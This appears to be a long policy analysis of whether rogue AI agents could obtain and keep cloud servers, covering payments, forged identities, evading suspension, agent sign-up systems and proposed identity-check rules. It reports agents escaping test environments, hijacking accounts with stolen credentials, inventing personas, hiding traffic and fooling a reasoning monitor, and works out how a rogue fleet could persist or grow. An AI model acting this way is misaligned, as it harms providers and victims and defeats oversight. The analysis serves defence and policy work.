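Anthropic published a fuller investigation in September 2026, describing how the model tried to pay for the phone number. The model tried to use login details for online payment companies and looked for cryptocurrency to spend, but neither attempt worked. RepliBench had found that models handled cryptocurrency transactions well and had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. An agent may therefore be able to make payments but have no funds.

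A human fraudster usually starts with some money, or at least a stolen card. A rogue agent could start with free credit, which pays for small servers but not for the cards, codes and documents it might need to get more accounts. After that, it would need an income or a person willing to support it. The income wouldn't have to be large, since the fleet of 100 small servers costs only $40 a day.

Agents can also be bad at managing money. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, describes an agent whose operator asked it to scan a small hobbyist network. A VPS costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. The agent started five machines with 48 virtual processors each, and the operator got a bill for $6,531 after 24 hours. AWS later reduced it to $1,894, and the operator asked other hobbyists for donations.

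That agent was using its operator's account, not a fraudulent one. Most new accounts wouldn't have let it spend so much. One shop advertised a quota of 32 virtual processors as a selling point, and even that is too small for one of those machines. On a fraudulent account, an agent that starts everything its quota allows will reach the billing threshold within hours or days, and the provider will then try to charge a card that may not work. To keep the account for long, an agent would have to spend as little as possible, which this one failed to do even though a real person was paying.

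### Identity checks

Models failed RepliBench's identity check partly because they couldn't draw a convincing identity card. Some wrote code that drew a crude card from simple shapes, while others used an image generator or combined the two methods. AISI expected the scores to rise substantially because better image generators had come out since the test. Its later report gives a combined success rate, so it doesn't show how much models have improved at this task.

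Even if models still couldn't draw, the old result would be weak evidence about fraud today, because an agent could buy a forgery as people do. OnlyFake charged $15 for one. A check that requires live video of the applicant is harder to pass, since the agent has no face to match the document. AISI concluded that agents would struggle to use the ordinary financial system without "human enablers". One person paid to appear on camera could provide the face, but would also be a witness the police could find.

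Many sign-ups don't involve a document. Document checks matter more when an agent wants a large quota, and then a forged licence may not be enough without a good reason for using so much computing. An agent could make up a reason as easily as Parks did, and answer follow-up questions at any hour. The GitHub incident shows that an agent will invent people to support its story, and that one careful person can see through them.

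### Moving the work before a suspension

The 2025 models were weakest at keeping access to machines. The best evidence that newer ones are better at it comes from an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's servers. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). The agent carried out about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. Its sessions were short-lived, so to continue from one to the next it stored data on public file-sharing services and retrieved it later.

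An agent on disposable servers would need much the same skill. A provider may close an account without notice, so the agent has to keep its notes somewhere else and have another server ready. This is fairly easy for an agent that uses somebody else's model, because its program and notes may take up no more space than a few photographs.

Fast setup would also make it less effective for the provider to close accounts quickly. In the earlier example of accounts that lasted one day, half a day of setup doubled the attempts needed, to about 800 a day. If an agent could prepare a server in ten minutes, setup would take less than 1% of the day, and the number would fall to just over 400. Closing accounts within a day would still force the operator to make far more attempts than closing them after ten days, but fewer than if someone set up each server by hand.

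Four and a half days is short compared with the years FUNNULL spent replacing its servers. Hugging Face also detected the agent and stopped it, partly with its own AI-based defences.

### Avoiding links between accounts

The agents in AISI's test were careless about leaving links between their accounts. One left public messages on GitHub that invited other agents to work with it on the challenge and included instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts instead of signing up for their own, but anyone who discovered one agent could have followed the messages to the others. If agents running a fleet of servers did the same, a provider could close many accounts at once.

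The agent behind the fake identities showed some awareness of the problem. When someone challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. But its efforts to hide also exposed it, because AISI's security team noticed data leaving through a network that people use to conceal where their traffic comes from. Within about an hour, the team had stopped the tests and isolated the machines, three days after the unauthorised activity began.

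Copies of one model may also be easy to link because their shared training may lead them to invent similar names, write similar emails and set up their servers in the same order. A provider that has studied one of them may learn to recognise the rest. But human operators get careless, as PurpleUrchin's did when they left their tools in a public library. An agent could keep a separate history for each of 100 invented customers without becoming careless through boredom, provided that its plan included this. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether agents can run many accounts for months without a provider connecting them, and there is less evidence on this job than on any of the others.

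### Has an agent already got servers by deceit?

None of the 2026 incidents described here involved an agent deceiving a provider to open a server account. The agents in AISI's test opened GitHub accounts under false identities, and AISI's summary doesn't mention rented servers. Mythos 5 opened a PyPI account, which let it publish software but not run servers.

OpenAI's agent mostly used access that belonged to other people. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the agent broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials. A week later, OpenAI said the agent had also entered four accounts at four other online services, using credentials their owners had left exposed on the internet. One account belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, according to *OpenAI says rogue AI agent accessed more services after Hugging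 Face incident* (Lacsina). Because the agent hijacked existing accounts rather than creating fraudulent ones, it skipped every stage of sign-up.

IST classifies the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI as "unauthorized resource acquisition". The label fits agents that took access nobody had given them, but IST applies it even to reaching the open internet from a closed test, so it doesn't imply that the agents rented computers.

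After its first three incidents, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no case as serious as the four it knew about by then. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases from October, none of which involved opening a server account. Claude had used a basic flaw in a server's software to run commands on it, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits, and reached data that should have required a token or a fee.

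The nearest case is more innocent. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services He Never Asked For* (Smith, 2026) reports that the software executive Christian Posta asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it and also signed him up for AWS services. The sign-up was a problem for Posta, who hadn't agreed to buy anything, but it wasn't an attempt to pass off a false identity.

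The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that agents can't do this. All the agents in the tests already had a machine to run on, so they had little reason to rent one. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise they were working on, and an agent that isn't trying to keep running after its task has no use for a spare server. The disclosures also come from AI companies and a government laboratory looking through their own records. If a criminal had an agent open accounts, they might not know, and the cloud provider might see only another fraudulent customer.

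Hijacking accounts may also remain easier than creating them. An agent that finds a working key to someone's account doesn't need a phone number, a card or a face scan, and it inherits the owner's quota and payment history. But the owner may notice and lock it out.

### A small server or a rack of GPUs

The program that directs an agent can run on a $5 VPS while an AI company runs the model and charges for each use. A new cloud account then allows everything the agent needs from the cloud provider.

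But the agent does need an account at the AI company. That company may refuse a stolen card, as Anthropic did with the $200 purchase that Recorded Future traced. It can also see what the agent asks the model to do, which a cloud provider normally can't. If all the agent's servers rely on one account at the AI company, closing that account stops them all, even if the agent has kept its cloud accounts separate.

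Anthropic's experience suggests that this kind of monitoring is useful but can fail. The company says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its main incidents. But when it tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, they missed the PyPI attack because they accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation.

An agent can escape the AI company's control by running its own copy of a model, using weights that are either stolen or free for anyone to download. AISI estimated that the best downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and noted that users can cheaply remove their safeguards. If a closed model can keep obtaining accounts today, a downloadable model, which no company can switch off, will probably be able to do so within a year.

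The number of GPUs needed to run such a model can be estimated from their memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 GB if each parameter is compressed to four bits. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a machine with eight of them has 640 GB, enough to hold the model with some memory left to run it. At the invented price of $30 an hour used earlier, that machine costs $720 a day, as much as 1,800 small servers at 40 cents a day each. A model that took up 5,000 GB would need at least eight such machines, at $5,760 a day.

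Splitting a large model between machines makes it fragile, because the model stops if any of them is missing. If it runs on eight machines, each on a separate account with a 10% chance of closing on any day, the chance that all eight survive the day is only 43%. Two spare machines raise the chance that at least eight survive to 93%, but the agent then pays for two machines that do nothing most of the time. A fleet of small servers is less fragile because each server can work alone, and the agent carries on as long as one is still running.

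### Could rogue agents multiply?

METR, the AI evaluation organisation, concluded in its November 2024 analysis that no decisive barrier would stop rogue agents from multiplying to large numbers. On this view, agents wouldn't need to fool AWS, because GPUs are scattered around the world in data centres, offices and gaming computers, and nobody keeps track of them all. Some rental companies ask their customers for very little information. One participant in the online debate about rogue agents said they had rented 24 H100s, enough to run three copies of the trillion-parameter model, the week before without any identity check. An agent with money could also act through front companies and hired people. If it divided itself into separate groups, the authorities would have to find each one, and human criminal networks organised this way have been very hard to eliminate.

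People who defend this position often claim only that a concerted effort might fail to shut down every rogue agent, not that rogue agents could get a twentieth of the world's GPUs or compete with a large AI company.

METR nevertheless gave the threat lower priority than others. A good argument for this is that an agent that can keep itself running can't necessarily do great damage. It would probably also need further abilities, much more hardware, or a position of trust inside an important organisation. An AI that already had such a position might be more dangerous if it stayed there than if it escaped.

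Sceptics doubt that rogue agents would be much of a threat. Such agents would have to hide from the companies and governments hunting for them, and would leave more traces the more work they did. One sceptic accepts that it is hard to stop agents from making money through crime, but thinks it is relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computing. Legitimate companies would also have far more GPUs than the agents, and could use their own AI models to help with the search.

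Quotas support the sceptics' view of large clouds, because an agent can't get around a GPU quota of zero by opening more accounts. But they don't stop an agent from renting from a small company that doesn't check its customers, or from getting somebody to buy hardware for it. So an agent that runs its own weights would probably not depend on fraudulent accounts at AWS, Azure or Google Cloud, and those companies' controls wouldn't determine whether it survived.

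With small servers, whether the agent could keep up depends mainly on how many it wants. The earlier example was a fleet of 100 servers, with five on each account, a 10% daily chance of losing each account, and one sign-up in four succeeding. To double that fleet every month, the agent would have to add only about 2.3% a day on top of the 10% it replaces. After a year of doubling, it would have about 410,000 servers on 82,000 accounts. It would lose about 8,200 accounts a day and need nearly 33,000 sign-up attempts a day to replace them, several times PurpleUrchin's peak rate. The bill would be $164,000 a day. Providers would almost certainly notice, and every closure would give them more examples to learn from.

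Linked suspensions make rapid growth even harder. An agent with tens of thousands of accounts would need an enormous number of separate cards and phone numbers to keep one discovery from closing a large part of the fleet.

An agent that stayed at 100 servers would face much less pressure, especially if it spread them over several providers and did nothing conspicuous with them. A human group can keep going for years, as FUNNULL did, though FUNNULL had paying customers and probably people who opened accounts on its behalf.

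An agent that paid its bills might attract less attention than FUNNULL did. Cloud companies have little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time and harms nobody, even if somebody complains that the customer is an escaped AI. To avoid investigation, the agent would need an honest income, because victims of its scams or break-ins would eventually complain.

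## What changes when providers let AI agents open accounts?

Cloud companies have long treated automated sign-ups as a sign of abuse, and GitHub's puzzles were meant to stop them. In 2026 some providers began inviting agents to sign up on behalf of their users. Agents no longer have to pass for people to get accounts at those providers, and an automated sign-up there is no longer evidence of fraud. Honest customers' agents were already arriving in large numbers. Banna reports in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that agents make 70% of the requests for resources sent through the payments company's command-line program.

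### How an agent signs up through Stripe

On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare (2026), which hosts and protects websites, announced that AI agents could open accounts with it, start paid subscriptions, buy domain names and put applications online. Cloudflare designed the system with Stripe, which offers it as Stripe Projects.

The user starts by logging in to Stripe. The agent then fetches a machine-readable catalogue of services and picks one that suits the user's request. Stripe vouches for the user's identity to Cloudflare. If the user's email address already belongs to a Cloudflare account, Cloudflare asks the user to give the agent access. If it doesn't, Cloudflare creates an account without a sign-up form. Either way, the agent gets an access key for the account. For a paid service, Stripe also sends a payment token, which Cloudflare can charge in place of a card. Neither Cloudflare nor the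 agent sees the card number.

For an AI agent to open a Cloudflare account, the user has to log in to Stripe, accept Cloudflare's terms of service, and add a payment method if none is on file, although Cloudflare says accepting the terms is the only human step. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists these three steps and a fourth, deciding whether to accept the agent's changes to the code.

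A person may not even need to accept each provider's terms, because Stripe has an option that accepts them without a prompt. Blaxel, a computing company in the catalogue, says agents can open paid accounts there "without human intervention after the initial setup". A user can therefore give permission once, and the agent may later open accounts at companies the user has never heard of.

Cloudflare says the agent can spend at most $100 a month at any one provider by default. Kernel, another company in the catalogue, says the default is often $50. Stripe lists more than 60 providers and describes 14 of them as offering hosting. Because the limit applies to each provider separately, an agent that used all 14 with a $100 limit at each could spend $1,400 a month.

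Stripe enforces the limit when a provider tries to charge the token. Lahtinen (2026) explains in *Your agent can now provision Prisma Postgres through Stripe* that Stripe rejects an upgrade that costs more than the limit allows, and counts charges for extra usage towards the same limit. This protects the user from a surprise bill, but a provider that measures usage late could still supply more computing than the token will cover.

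### How a coding agent opens an AWS account

AWS used to bar customers from creating a standalone account through a command-line program, and its documentation for China still has that rule. On 24 November 2026 Rohini Gaonkar, an AWS employee who promotes the company to developers, published "I Let Claude Code Create My AWS Account", in which she did roughly that with Anthropic's coding agent.

Ganglani's post describes the steps. The user asks the agent to set up AWS, and the agent calls a sign-up tool that AWS provides through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. AWS creates a "project", which contains an AWS account with settings that AWS has chosen. It then gives the agent temporary credentials, which the agent can use to rent machines.

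Ganglani counts one human approval in the agent's route, compared with several steps in AWS's browser sign-up. The agent presumably still depends on somebody's login, but if it can use a person's browser and read their email, it could do most of the rest.

Once the account exists, the agent can keep its access for up to 90 days before a person has to grant permission again in a browser, according to AWS's *Connect an AI coding tool*. Access lasts 12 hours, but AWS can renew it throughout that period. AWS holds the customer responsible for everything the agent does and for any charges.

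Short-lived credentials are safer if they are exposed. OpenAI's agent used exposed credentials to enter other services, but a key that expires after 12 hours would usually be useless by the time anyone found it.

The new account has fewer features than an ordinary AWS account. According to AWS's *Compare sign-up options*, its owner can't choose where the machines run, because AWS picks a region based on the contact details. AWS also leaves out Lightsail, its simplest VPS service, and Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where customers hire people for small online tasks, so an agent that needed a person to help it past a check would have to find one elsewhere. Upgrading to the paid plan unlocks more services and the optional spending limit, but Ganglani says the upgrade can't be undone.

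These restrictions wouldn't matter much to someone who wants a small disposable server, which the free plan includes. The plan also includes Bedrock, AWS's service for calling AI models. In principle, an agent could run its program on the server and call its model through the same account, without a separate account at an AI company. Heavy use of the model would soon exhaust the $100 credit, though, and AWS could shut down the server and cut off access to the model by closing that one account.

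### Sign-ups and purchases that nobody requested

An agent with permission to open accounts may open one its user didn't want. Christian Posta's agent signed him up for AWS services while fixing his computer, and Posta wasn't sure what else it had touched (Smith, 2026, *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*). Smith doesn't say whether the agent opened a new account or added services to one Posta already had. Posta works for Solo.io, which on 3 September released a free tool for monitoring agents on employees' laptops and plans a commercial product based on it. The company therefore has a reason to publicise the story, but the story is plausible.

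Cloudflare's own demonstration also seems to have gone slightly wrong. A commenter quoted by InfoQ noticed that the user asked for the domain superseal.club and the agent took superseal.cc. InfoQ also quotes Patrick Hughes, a developer, who imagines an agent that repeats a failed request overnight and spends $400 on a task that should have cost $5. A $100 limit would stop that agent at $100 if it was using only one provider. A limit wouldn't prevent a cheap purchase of the wrong thing, and buyers usually can't return a domain.

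Unrequested accounts could also help criminals. Ganglani notes that an account opened through an agent starts outside the controls of the user's employer. If the user also forgets about it, nobody is watching for unfamiliar machines or rising charges. A thief who hijacked it might therefore keep it far longer than an account whose owner logs in every day, though this is an inference and no such case seems to be public.

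### Does delegated sign-up help fraudsters?

The providers argue that they know more about a customer who comes through Stripe than about a stranger who fills in a form. Lahtinen, who works for the database host Prisma, writes that a user with a Stripe business account has an email address that is "already KYC-verified and tied to a real person". Prisma is therefore willing to create an account from that address alone. Blaxel gives a similar reason. Cloudflare presents the spending limit as protection against an agent that "goes a bit overboard".

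All of them want customers to use the system, but the argument is reasonable, if limited. Charles Parks, who twice returned to a provider under a new name, would have needed another Stripe account each time. But Stripe could truthfully have vouched for him, since he lied mainly about what the machines were for.

The assurance is only as reliable as the checks made by the company that gives it. Cloudflare says that "any platform with signed-in users" can take Stripe's role, and some platforms check only an email address. AWS's card-free route is already closer to that because it accepts GitHub logins. In the AI Security Institute's test, an agent opened GitHub accounts for people it had invented. AWS might still have asked for more proof, and nobody has reported an agent opening a GitHub account this way and then using it to open an AWS account.

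Delegated sign-up also makes a stolen or purchased parent account (the one whose owner the providers trust) more valuable. The companies don't say this in their announcements, but it follows from how the system works. A thief with a stolen card has to pass each provider's checks separately, while a thief who takes over a Stripe account can have an agent open accounts at one host after another, with Stripe vouching for the victim each time. The thief could presumably also raise the spending limit, which was designed to restrain an honest user's agent, because Stripe lets account holders change it. Sellers already charge more for aged accounts, and they could charge still more for a login that opens a dozen others.

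The earlier fleet of 100 servers needed 20 accounts. Suppose half of Stripe's 14 hosts rent out suitable servers and each lets the fleet's owner run five per parent account. One parent account would then support 35 servers, so three would be enough for the whole fleet. At $5 a month per server, each parent account would spend at most $25 a month at each host, well below either default limit.

But he would lose a third of his fleet whenever he lost a parent account. Stripe shows the account holder what each provider has charged, so a victim who looked would see the charges from all seven hosts together, and Stripe could presumably cancel all the payment tokens at once. A hijacked parent account therefore suits someone who needs many servers for a few hours better than someone who wants to keep them for months.

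If the card behind the parent account is stolen, the providers may still bear the loss. According to Lahtinen, the provider requests each payment from Stripe, so it is presumably still the merchant that faces the chargeback.

People already trade in one kind of parent identity. Dekker (2026), in *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market*, found that people were creating free AWS Builder IDs in bulk and that sellers offered such accounts cheaply for the AI access that comes with them. This suggests that free identities attract bulk fraud as soon as they give access to something worth reselling, though it isn't evidence of a trade in servers, because a Builder ID can't run a server by itself.

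Letting AI agents open accounts probably most helps people who couldn't have written sign-up software themselves. One sarcastic commenter quoted by InfoQ said that having to register domains by hand had been holding back his fraud. But serious fraudsters such as PurpleUrchin had automated their sign-ups long before providers allowed agents to open accounts, and they gain little from an official route that requires a verified user.

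An official sign-up route for agents might make the ordinary form easier to defend. Honest agents would have less reason to imitate a person in a browser, so a provider could treat that imitation as more suspicious. This would work only if honest users chose the official route, and many will probably tell their agent to fill in the ordinary form instead.

A rogue agent has no user for Stripe to vouch for, so it would have to steal, buy or borrow a parent account.

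### Can websites tell which agents to trust?

Several companies have proposed ways for an agent to identify itself when it buys something. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes a cryptographic method that merchants can use to recognise agents Visa has approved. In such schemes, the agent typically signs each request with a secret key, and the merchant checks the signature using a published key. Another program can't impersonate the agent unless it steals the secret key. However, an approved agent can still work for a customer with a stolen card, because the signature only identifies the agent.

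Other proposals cover payment. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes a standard, created by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta, for how an agent fills a basket, checks out and passes on a payment token. Stripe also supports Visa's and Mastercard's own tokens for agents. Analysts quoted in American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* say these tokens carry a record of what the customer intended to buy. If merchants enforced that record, a token meant for a $5 server couldn't pay for a rack of GPUs.

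AWS is working on the same problem inside its own cloud. AWS (2026) says that customers can log what agents do through its MCP server, which it opened to everyone in May, but Ganglani warns that the new accounts can hide whether a person or an agent took an action. In early December AWS previewed a separate identity for each agent, along with dollar limits on what customers spend on models through Bedrock, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). These identities would help a customer work out which of its agents rented a machine, but AWS couldn't use them to determine whether the customer was honest.

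Adoption is uneven. Stripe Projects had 49 providers when Banna wrote about it in June and now has more than 60, but most offer services for software developers, and none of the three large clouds is included. *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software, Adds Credit Card Checkout* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS's software marketplace began accepting purchases by agents at the end of November. American customers can now buy some of its products with a card and an email address, without an AWS account. It isn't clear how many merchants check for Visa's signatures.

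A missing signature is useful evidence of fraud only when most honest agents sign their requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents make 1,000 sign-ups, 100 of them fraudulent, and that no fraudulent agent has a valid signature. If 20% of the honest agents sign, 820 sign-ups arrive unsigned and 12% of those are fraudulent, barely more than the 10% among all sign-ups. If 95% sign, 145 arrive unsigned and 69% of those are fraudulent. A provider that refused every unsigned agent would turn away 720 honest customers in the first case and 45 in the second.

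## Would compulsory identity checks cut off the supply?

AWS can admit most new customers without a card because no general American rule requires it to identify them. The US government has been working on such a rule since 19 January 2021, when President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. The order directed the Commerce Department to make American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers verify their foreign customers' identities. It was aimed at foreign hackers who rented American servers, used them for an attack, and moved to new ones before investigators could get the provider's records.

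### The 2024 proposal

The department published its proposal three years later, on 29 January 2024. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) would have made every American provider run a customer identification programme, a written procedure for collecting and checking customers' details. The provider would ask every customer for a name, address, source of payment, email address and phone number, and record the IP addresses from which they used the account. It would have to verify the identities of foreign customers only. It could use documents, other evidence or both, as long as it reached a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. It would keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

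The proposal covered VPSs, free trials and content delivery networks like FUNNULL's, as well as existing accounts. The bureau asked for comments on whether providers should question a foreign customer again when an account came back into use after two years of inactivity. Such a check would have caused problems for buyers of aged accounts.

A customer can hide behind a company, so the provider would also have to identify the company's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of it or has substantial control over it. If five foreign partners each owned a fifth of a company, none would meet the ownership test, and the provider would have to verify only those with substantial control. These checks would not have exposed Charles Parks, because the provider would not have had to verify an American.

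The department was worried about resellers because a foreign reseller may keep no record of who uses its servers. American resellers would count as providers, while foreign ones would need their own identification programmes. An American provider with evidence that a foreign reseller wasn't running one would have 30 days to end the relationship. In theory this would have obliged Amazon to drop FUNNULL, but Amazon was already suspending FUNNULL's accounts whenever it recognised them.

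The rules for foreign resellers came from a second order, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which also added a duty to report some AI training. When a foreign customer used a provider's machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have to identify the customer to the department and disclose the training run. The department planned to define "large" later, possibly by the amount of computing. A rogue agent that only ran a copy of an existing model on rented GPUs would probably not trigger a report, unless it rented enough machines to train a large model of this kind.

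### Where the rule stands in December 2026

The department doesn't appear to have published a final version of the rule. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reports and the duty on foreign resellers. He left his own 2021 order in place. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

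Official documents since then suggest that the rule is dormant. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal 2026 lists the bureau's three most important planned rules, which concern AI exports, copper tariffs and drones. The White House reviews significant rules before agencies publish them. *Executive Order Review Search Results*, its list of the 187 reviews pending on 4 December 2026, includes only one rule from the bureau, about equipment for separating lithium isotopes, so a final rule on cloud customers is not imminent.

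It is less clear whether the department has formally withdrawn the proposal. A summary of the department's agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg doesn't list it as pending, completed or withdrawn, but the summary covers only rules that affect international trade.

### What the checks would cost

The department estimated that checking one customer would take a manager 20 minutes and cost $39. It assumed that each provider would check between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year, which must be far too low for a company the size of AWS.

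The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting and cloud companies, commented on the proposal and called the department's estimates unrealistic. It cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each identity review. But most of those banks did 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month, and nearly all had at least 500 employees working on them, so each employee completed at most eight a month. Those must be long investigations of complicated customers, which no host would do for someone renting a $5 server.

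Even $39 is a lot for a budget host. If the host makes $1 a month on a $5 server, as in the earlier example, the check uses up more than three years of profit from that server. Automated checks cost less per customer, but the host has to build or buy them. One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering and more than $1 million to set up a programme. The department allowed 80 hours of a manager's time, or $9,440, to develop one. A million dollars looks high for a host that can buy its checks from a specialist, as Hetzner did, but the department's figure doesn't seem to include any engineering.

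The coalition also objected on privacy grounds. To work out which customers are foreign, a provider would probably have to check Americans too. Honest people may not want to trust a small host with a copy of their passport, particularly if they live under a government that punishes dissent. The coalition expects some of them to give false details and others to move to foreign providers.

A little evidence suggests that compulsory checks drive customers away. NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), a draft report by a committee that advises the president on telecommunications security, mentions a company whose business suffered in a country with compulsory checks because customers didn't want to hand over the extra information. The report doesn't name the company or the country.

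### Would they reduce abuse?

NSTAC concluded that the checks would be "unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers, and the coalition quotes the same finding from the final report. The committee's reasons are good, even though its members come largely from telecommunications and technology companies, which had an interest in avoiding the rule. The state-backed hackers who most worry investigators are also the best at passing for Americans. A compulsory check would increase demand for stolen identities, and some attackers would rent servers from foreign hosts that don't cooperate with American police.

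Some government officials who spoke to NSTAC thought that standard records would make threats easier to monitor, but one admitted having no data on whether the requirement would be useful. The coalition treats this lack of data as an argument against the rule. It is a fair argument against imposing large costs, but it doesn't show that the checks would fail. NSTAC had seen no rigorous study of any of the options.

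Many of the 21 comments the department received in an earlier round in 2021 supported the record-keeping rules, and commenters generally favoured verifying all prospective customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to meet the objections by letting each provider design its own checks and by dropping the national identity numbers envisaged in the 2021 order. It also offered an exemption to providers that could show they had a good programme for deterring abuse.

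The records might be more useful than the check itself, because a payment trail or an internet address can help the police even when the name on the account is false. Singapore's police traced Ho Jun Jia through a user ID and arrested him about 20 months after AWS closed his account. The proposal would have required providers to keep their records for two years, just long enough to cover that delay.

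If the department went ahead anyway, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted it to exempt products aimed at individuals and small businesses. For other products, the coalition wanted providers to be allowed to treat anyone who signed up from an American internet address as American. The exemption would cover almost all the disposable servers criminals use. Foreigners could pass as American by routing their connections through the United States, which the coalition itself says attackers already do.

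### India and Russia

India has had compulsory checks since 2022. On 28 April that year, its computer emergency team, CERT-In, issued directions to data centres, cloud and VPS companies, and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which route customers' traffic through their own servers. The companies must record each customer's validated name, address and phone number and the purpose of the rental, and keep the records for at least five years after the customer leaves. CERT-In gave them until late September to start validating these details.

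ExpressVPN, NordVPN and Surfshark removed their servers from India in response to the directions, but ExpressVPN and Surfshark kept offering Indian internet addresses from machines in other countries. AWS, Microsoft and Google kept their Indian data centres. The VPN companies are a poor guide to how an ordinary host would react, because they sell privacy.

Russia passed a stricter law in July 2023. Hosting companies must join a state register, identify their customers and cooperate with the security services, and since 1 February 2024 companies outside the register may not offer hosting in Russia. A few hundred companies joined. In July 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Russian host that it accused of renting servers to ransomware and data-theft gangs. Some of that business may have predated the law, but an identity rule can't do much if the host is willing to serve criminals. A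 dissident might also refuse to give his name to a host that must cooperate with the security services.

Neither country seems to have published a count of abuse before and after its rule. Even a fall in malicious servers inside India wouldn't settle the question, because criminals might have moved to Singapore. NSTAC could have looked for such evidence, but it wrote in its draft that no comparable rules for internet companies existed outside the United States, even though CERT-In had issued its directions more than a year earlier. A few lines later in the same draft, NSTAC describes the company that lost business to another government's checks.

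Compulsory checks in other industries have not stopped fraud. Hong Kong's banks must identify their customers, yet fraudsters opened accounts with AI-altered photographs. Japan's photo-identification rules have probably helped make verification codes sent to Japanese phone numbers expensive, but vendors still sell them.

### Checking only the large GPU orders

Some researchers want cloud companies to check customers for a different reason, to help governments regulate AI. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out that governments mostly rely on AI companies to report on themselves. Developers train the most advanced models in data centres with tens of thousands of specialised processors, which they often rent, so the data centre's owner could keep the systems secure, record who used how much computing, verify customers and some facts about their work, and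 cut off those who broke the rules. The paper's examples of what a provider might shut down include an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, as a rogue agent that copies itself would.

The coalition argues that providers can't see what their customers run, so they can't know who is training a model. Heim and colleagues think that billing records and basic technical data would probably show whether a customer was training a model or running one, and how much computing the job used, without anyone reading the customer's code. They agree that providers can't yet verify finer details such as the training data. A provider could probably report a very large training run, but it would struggle to judge whether the finished model was good at hacking. A reporting rule based on the amount of computing is therefore much more practical than one based on what the model can do.

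Heim and colleagues have in mind checks on jobs that cost tens of millions of dollars or more. At $720 a day, the eight-GPU machine in the earlier example would take 38 years to run up a $10 million bill. Checks at that level would miss a rogue agent running its own copy of a model. To catch the agent, a government would have to require checks on orders as small as a single eight-GPU machine.

Checking only customers who want eight-GPU machines would affect far fewer people than a rule for every server. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider gets a million new customers a year and 1% of them want such a machine. At $39 each, checking everyone would cost $39 million and checking the 1% would cost $390,000. The provider could also afford to check those few more thoroughly, since a $500 review costs less than a day's rent on the machine and would pay for someone to call the company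 the customer claims to work for.

Large clouds already do something similar through their GPU quotas, so a compulsory check would matter most at rental companies that ask customers few questions. Many of those companies may be outside the United States. Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because otherwise AI developers could move to the countries with the loosest rules.

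American policy has since concentrated on who may buy the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the government reviews applications to export them, and the Department of Commerce plans a new framework for AI exports to replace one it stopped enforcing. An export licence affects the people who later rent a chip only if its conditions cover them.

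For ordinary servers, the main alternative to identity checks is closer cooperation between providers. Kelly and Saade argue in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* that sign-up checks would cost a great deal and reduce risk very little. They would build on the proposed exemption with a consortium of providers that looks for abuse throughout an account's life. Members could use federated learning, in which each company trains a shared detection model on its own records and passes on what the model has learned but not the records. This might have helped against FUNNULL, which spread its servers over many hosts. The idea is still only a proposal, and Kelly and Saade developed it over a year of discussions with providers, who would naturally prefer it to a compulsory check.

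### The effect on each source of accounts

Suppose the United States went further than the 2024 proposal and required every customer, American or foreign, to show an identity document before starting even a free server.

Compulsory identity checks would have the most effect on repeated free trials, because a person who has to show a passport can't easily sign up again as a new customer. Buying a forged licence for $9 wouldn't make sense for a cryptocurrency miner, since $100 of AWS credit mines only about $1.90. It might still be worthwhile for someone who wanted the servers for something else. The checks would also inconvenience honest customers, whose coding agents could no longer open AWS accounts until the customers had proved who they were.

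People who use stolen cards would have to pay for forged documents as well. The owner of the 100-server fleet made eight sign-up attempts a day at $5 each. A $15 forgery for each attempt would raise his costs from $40 to $160 a day. If the check also caught half of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, he would need 16 attempts a day, which would cost $320, or about $117,000 a year. No miner could afford that, but the average FUNNULL victim's loss would cover it.

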